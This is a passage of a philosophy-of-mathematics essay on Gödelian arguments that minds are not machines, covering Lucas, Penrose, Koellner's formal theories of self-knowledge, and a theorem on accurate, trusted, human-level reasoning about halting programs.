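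Koellner shows how hard it can be to know that a system is consistent. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, is equivalent to a statement of the form "every number has property P", where a calculation can check whether any given number has P. Let S be PA with the hypothesis as an extra axiom. If the hypothesis is false, PA can verify a counterexample, so S is inconsistent. If it is true, S is sound and therefore consistent. Anyone who wants to assert the Gödel sentence of S on the grounds that S is consistent must therefore first settle the Riemann hypothesis.

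Lucas could appeal to an idealised mind, but his argument needs one that can recognise the consistency of every consistent theory. Such a mind could settle every statement of the same form as the Riemann hypothesis. No machine can do this, so Lucas would be assuming his conclusion that minds are not machines.

Lucas recognised that his argument needed a claim about consistency, and he defended a mind's right to assert its own consistency. He argued that thought would be impossible otherwise, and that people withdraw contradictions when they find them, whereas an inconsistent theory proves everything. Putnam had suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines, but Lucas answered that they are fallible rather than inconsistent, since their contradictions are mistakes and not a settled policy.

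This is a fair description of most people, but a policy of removing contradictions does not make someone's present beliefs consistent. Frege did not want to contradict himself, yet Russell found a contradiction in his axioms.

The argument has another gap. Even if I am a machine and know that I am consistent, I can't write down my Gödel sentence without knowing which machine I am. Shapiro (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, endorses this objection, which goes back to Benacerraf. Shapiro concludes that if a suitably idealised version of me is a particular machine, I cannot prove with mathematical certainty that it is, although I might have very good inductive evidence.

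### What a mind can know about being a machine

Reinhardt made these questions precise by adding a symbol for "the mind can prove that" to the language of arithmetic. Koellner uses a theory of this kind that also includes Tarski's axioms for truth. In this theory, the mind knows the axioms of PA and every logical truth. It knows whatever follows from things it knows, everything it knows is true, and whenever it knows something, it knows that it knows it. Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of this theory. The results about machines are:

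- "The mind is some machine" is consistent with the theory, as Reinhardt proved.
- "The mind knows that it is some machine" is also consistent with it. Reinhardt conjectured this, and the logician Timothy Carlson proved it in 2000.
- "There is a particular machine that the mind knows itself to be" contradicts the theory, as Reinhardt proved.

A machine can therefore know that it is truthful and that it is a machine, provided it does not know which one. Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, proves that a truthful machine can instead know its exact code without knowing that it is truthful. For each number n, Alexander takes a theory that includes arithmetic and the claim "what I know is exactly what program n lists". By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is an n for which program n lists exactly what follows from the theory for n, so the machine's claim about its own code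 is true.

Suppose neuroscientists could extract a program from someone's brain that captured everything an idealised version of that person could prove. The person could not be mathematically certain both that this was the right program and that it produced only true statements. But they could still have good evidence for both, and the program could still be the right one.

This shows that nobody can use these axioms to refute the claim that the mind is a machine, but not that the claim is true. Koellner notes that the axioms include every assumption that Lucas and Penrose stated explicitly in the original argument.

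Penrose's 1994 book contains a newer argument that avoids some of these objections. Suppose I am machine F. I know that what I prove is true, so F is sound, and so is F together with the true statement "I am F". The Gödel sentence of this enlarged theory must therefore be true. But I derived that sentence by supposing that I am F, so the enlarged theory should prove it, which is impossible.

Koellner (2018) holds in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* that this argument needs notions of truth and provability that apply to sentences containing those same notions. He sets out a natural theory of this kind, DTK, in which Gödel's disjunction is provable but Penrose's argument is invalid. DTK neither proves nor refutes either half of the disjunction, and adding stronger principles about provability does not change this. Koellner sees reasons to think that no plausible change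 to the theory of truth will change it either.

*Penrose New Argument and Paradox* similarly concludes that no consistent theory can formalise the argument in a straightforward way. It also describes a theory in which Penrose's overall strategy works, but finds the resulting argument implausible because it depends on a pathological feature.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that we can reason coherently about our own mathematical attitudes. The sentence "I do not know this sentence" illustrates the problem. If I knew it, it would be true, and so I would not know it. Therefore I do not know it, which makes the sentence true. But I seem to have just proved it, and so to know it after all. Until someone resolves this paradox, "everything I can prove" is an unreliable starting point for any argument about machines.

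### An advantage that comes from trust

A recent theorem in computer science seems to give people an advantage over AI systems. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, consider a system A that examines programs and answers "always halts", "does not always halt" or "don't know". They define three properties:

- A is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. "Don't know" does not count as wrong.
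- A group of people trusts A if they assume that A is accurate. They may have a proof, test results or some other reason, and they may be mistaken.
- A has human-level reasoning if it can solve every case for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level in these senses. The proof uses a program G that takes as input a program P and a record of a run of A. G checks whether the record shows a genuine run in which A concluded that P always halts. If so, G runs P on the same input and outputs something different from P's output. Otherwise G halts at once.

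If A is accurate, G always halts, because it runs P only when A has correctly concluded that P always halts. But A can never conclude this about G. If it did, there would be a record R of that run, and on the input (G, R), G would have to output something different from its own output. Someone who trusts A can therefore prove that G always halts, even though A can never reach that conclusion.

The person's proof assumes that A is accurate, which the person takes on trust. Without this assumption, the person can prove only that *if* A is accurate, then G always halts, and a machine can prove that too. If A is inaccurate, the conclusion may be false. For example, if A wrongly reports that some program always halts, G may run that program and never stop.

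A second machine can also have this advantage, because it can give the right answer about G if it assumes that A is accurate. And if some program duplicated a person's own accurate verdicts, there would be a version of G that this person could not certify but that a colleague who assumed those verdicts were accurate could. The theorem compares a reasoner that may assume A is accurate with A itself, which cannot act on that assumption in this case without making a mistake.

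Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that human reasoning is generally superior, and note that A might still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also point out that training a new system to recognise G only creates a new program that the new system cannot certify.

Another of their theorems says that for a time limit of, say, a billion steps, there is a program that does not halt within the limit, but about which an accurate A must answer "don't know" unless A itself runs for nearly a billion steps. Someone who trusts A has a short proof that the program won't halt in time. As with adding Con(PA) to PA, the extra assumption that A is accurate replaces an enormous calculation, but it helps only if it is true.

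### Enhancing a human mind

A drug, a brain implant or a better education might give someone more speed and memory, new concepts, or a better sense of which axioms are plausible. The closure argument has different consequences for each of these improvements.

If a mind reasons from fixed axioms by fixed rules, the closure argument is right that extra speed and memory do not add to what it can prove in principle. But the idealised mind in these debates already has unlimited speed and memory. In Koellner's theory, it knows even logical truths with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. No enhancement could bring an actual person close to that, but someone who went from following proofs of a thousand steps to following proofs of a million could verify many theorems for the first time.

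New concepts are harder to classify. Some only abbreviate what a person could already express, so they add nothing to the closure, though they can shorten proofs greatly. Others cannot be defined in the old language. For example, arithmetical truth cannot be defined in the language of arithmetic, and a person who learns this concept can prove Con(PA) by using induction on sentences that contain it.

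Whether this goes beyond the person's original axioms depends on how broadly they accepted induction. If they accepted it only for properties they could already express, applying it to truth requires new axioms. If they accepted it for any property they might ever come to understand, they are applying a principle they already held. But that principle is not a fixed list of axioms in a fixed language, so the closure argument does not apply to it. There would again be a limit only if a program determined which concepts the person would acquire and what they would assert about them.

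An axiom that someone adopts because it seems plausible can lie outside the closure of their old axioms. If the argument for implicit commitment is right, some additions, such as Con(PA), are less of a departure for someone who already accepts PA, but they still enlarge the closure. To show that the person is still limited, a defender of the closure argument has to treat their sense of plausibility as part of a program. If the person is also a closed system, never withdraws an axiom and asserts only truths, then the theorem about the whole procedure applies, and there are some truths they will never reach.

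People observe the world and change their minds, and a machine could change its mind too. Lucas discusses a suggestion by the logician Hartley Rogers that a machine might adopt unproved statements such as Goldbach's conjecture as axioms and drop them if they led to a contradiction. Lucas objects that Gödel's method would still produce a truth that this machine could not assert, since it follows definite rules. His objection is correct if a program can list the axioms that the machine keeps, but there may be no such program for a machine that works by trial and error. Such a machine will sometimes be wrong, however, as Turing's remark about infallible machines suggests.

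Lucas's other, stronger objection to Rogers is that the machine might adopt the negation of its Gödel sentence, which is false but causes no contradiction. This objection applies equally to enhanced people. An implant could make the negation of Con(PA) seem obvious, and its owner would never run into a contradiction that revealed the mistake.
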